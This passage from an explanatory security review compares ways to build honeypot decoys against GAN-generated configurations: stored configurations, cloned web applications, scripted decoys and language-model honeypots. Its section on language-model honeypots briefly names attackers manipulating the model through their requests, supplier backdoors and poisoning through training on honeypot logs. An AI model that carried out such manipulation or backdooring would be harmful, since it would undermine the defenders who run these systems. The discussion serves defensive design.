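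Decoys that intruders may have recognised also need replacing. An attacker can keep a list of their addresses, so a new configuration at an old address may not be enough. Abrupt changes would also attract suspicion, such as a storage device turning into a router overnight or 50 machines changing on the same day. The operator can instead retire decoys gradually and introduce new ones at unused addresses. It can help to leave a few suspect decoys in place, because intruders who still avoid them may reveal which feature gives them away.

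Anything else built from the suspect logs needs review too, starting with blocking rules.

### Stored configurations

The simplest alternative to a GAN is to copy real configurations from a vetted collection. In Gabrys and colleagues' own test, decoys copied from stored configurations scored slightly higher than generated ones and were more varied, so these results give no reason to prefer the GAN.

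Storing a large collection of configurations is not much of a burden. HoneyGAN Pots gives avoiding the need to maintain one as one reason to use a GAN, but each of its configurations fits in about 40 bytes, so all 378,973 would take up about 15 megabytes. Keeping the collection current takes work, but a GAN needs fresh training data as well.

Stored configurations are also easier to check. A defender who wants 50 decoys can draw 50 records and have a person review each one, along with its original address, collection date and network. A generated configuration has no such history. False records can still enter the collection, but they cannot influence a discriminator or become more common through training. If a record turns out to be false, the defender can delete it and replace the decoys that used it without retraining.

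A GAN can produce configurations that are not in the collection of real ones, which might matter to someone who needs thousands of different decoys. But about half of the HoneyGAN Pots output matched real configurations, and nobody has shown that the new ones fool intruders better.

### Clones of real applications

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis, in *Defense of the Clones*, present PARALLAX, which automatically copies working websites built with Linux, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP language. PARALLAX finds the site's files, runs a second instance to find which database the site uses, and copies both into isolated containers on another computer. A language model replaces the private data it has identified with believable substitutes. This took less than seven minutes on average across five popular applications.

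Visitors who enter a wrong password go to the clone, where any password works. After ten minutes, PARALLAX blocks the visitor's address, deletes the clone and builds a fresh one. Rebuilding the clone removes the visitor's changes, so one intruder cannot alter what the next one finds.

In a two-month trial, the sites received more than 680,000 requests, of which 42,864 went to clones. Redirected visitors sent an average of 186 requests each, compared with 28 for everyone else. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis take this as evidence that the clones deceived attackers, but the groups already differed. Only visitors who tried to log in could reach a clone, and password-guessing programs send many requests whether or not they reach one. The sample was also small, since an average of 186 requests each means there were only about 230 redirected visitors.

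A clone avoids the risks of public scan data and has no discriminator to fool, but it creates other problems. PARALLAX's methods for finding private data disagreed widely. On average, searching for column names that suggest private data flagged 25% of database columns, tracking what logged-in users could see flagged 38%, measuring randomness flagged 5%, and the language model flagged 2%. Intruders can see any private data that PARALLAX misses, so Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suggest a human check for cautious users. The replacement step works on the database, so an operator should also search the copied files for passwords and access keys. The clone also runs the real site's code, so an attacker can look for flaws in it and then try them on the original.

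The redirection rule needs changing before ordinary use. An employee who mistyped a password once would land in the clone and lose access to the site ten minutes later, as would colleagues who shared the same IP address. An intruder could recognise the clone by entering an obviously wrong password and getting in. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis acknowledge that one failed login is not a robust trigger, and PARALLAX can use other signals.

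### Scripted decoys

InferD answers every request with a prepared reply. It runs no AI model and executes nothing that visitors send. An operating system rule also blocks new outgoing connections, so a programming error could not turn the honeypot into a relay for attacks. Visitors cannot train it to behave differently, but they can fill its logs with misleading entries.

Hammouchi and Lenzini considered putting a live model behind the decoys but rejected the idea for this purpose. A model would cost more to run, its response time would vary, and its replies would be hard to reproduce. It would also give attackers something new to manipulate. The stolen-credential programs they captured show that scripted replies can still produce useful intelligence, at least about automated attacks.

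However, a careful visitor can recognise that InferD's replies are scripted. InferD cannot reason, so a question with a checkable answer exposes it. It also replies in milliseconds, where a real model would take seconds, and an intruder can notice that commands have no effect. InferD's main replies come from sets of 40 to 60 variants. If it picked at random from 50, a visitor would have a better than even chance of receiving the same one twice within nine requests. InferD changes details such as identification numbers each time, but this only makes the repetition harder to notice.

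Ahmed, Sajid and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAGen*, use language models to write deceptive responses to malware, test the code against imitation malware, and deploy only the responses that pass. No model runs during an attack. ORCAGen works on infected computers instead of network honeypots, and it can handle only the behaviours its designers prepared for. The same approach would still suit a GAN. The builder could generate configurations in private, test and review them, and deploy a fixed set. This would remove feedback manipulation and let a person reject suspicious decoys, though planted patterns could still influence what the GAN proposes.

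### Language-model honeypots

Unlike a script or a GAN that generates configurations, a language model can answer requests that nobody anticipated. Bridges and colleagues argue that language models are too expensive to use against simple automated attacks and not convincing enough to fool skilled people. They think the models are best used against AI agents, which they might keep occupied for a long time while the agents' operators pay for every step.

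That benefit remains largely unproven, because most field tests attract unsophisticated traffic. The delay can give the honeypot away. In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, calls to the model took about 1.1 seconds on average, much longer than a real computer needs for most simple commands. Attackers could also run up the defender's bill by sending requests that require long answers.

Using an existing model without further training avoids the risk of planted scan records. But the visitor's words become part of the model's input, so the visitor can try to manipulate it in ways that a configuration GAN does not allow. The model may also contain a backdoor from its supplier. Training it further on honeypot logs would bring back the risk of poisoning.

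| Choice | Threats it avoids | Threats that remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted stored configurations | Discriminator evasion; hidden triggers; feedback manipulation | False records that pass review; flaws in the honeypot software |
| Clones of real applications | False scan data; discriminator evasion; feedback manipulation | Leaks of private data; takeover of real software; practice for attacks on the original |
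| Scripted decoys | Attacks on training; relaying, if outgoing connections are blocked | Recognition through repetition, timing or lack of effect |
| Language models without further training | Planted scan records; feedback manipulation | Manipulation through requests; supplier backdoors; high costs; telltale delays |

False log entries remain possible with every choice, since visitors always control what they send.

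### Choosing by setting

Decoys inside a company are usually meant mainly to raise an alarm when an intruder touches one. A few dozen are often enough, and staff can choose them by hand to match nearby machines, so a GAN adds work without improving the alarm.

Operators of an internet-facing research honeypot can experiment more freely. They may want to study GANs, and if a decoy is poor, they lose data rather than expose a company network. They should run stored configurations alongside the generated ones to tell whether the GAN made any difference.

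The case for adaptive GANs is weakest in industrial systems. Public scans of industrial equipment turn up many honeypots, and the guided AI agents tested by Cordeiro and colleagues recognised nearly all the standard industrial decoys they faced. A mistake that let visitors reach real controllers could have physical consequences. CISA's guidance includes a worked example for a medium-sized water utility. The steps Zorz describes don't require a generative model: the utility ranks its assets, designs decoys for them and tests the result with simulated attacks.

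| | Static internal decoys | Internet-facing research honeypot | Adaptive industrial honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start with** | False credentials and files, then vetted stored configurations | Scripted decoys or stored configurations | Fixed decoys based on verified equipment or firmware |
| **Use a GAN?** | Usually no | Yes, if the GAN is part of the research | Not at present, except in an isolated trial |
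| **Learning from visitors** | None | In reviewed batches, with a fixed version for comparison | Off by default; a specialist approves every change |
| **Required before release** | Review of every decoy; recognition test beside real machines | Poisoning drill for each generated class; recognition test; blocked outgoing attacks | Both drills; recognition test with real equipment; no route to working controllers |
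| **Reason to stop** | Intruders can use a decoy to reach real systems | Nobody can trace a decoy to its model and data | The team cannot freeze learning and restore a fixed version quickly |
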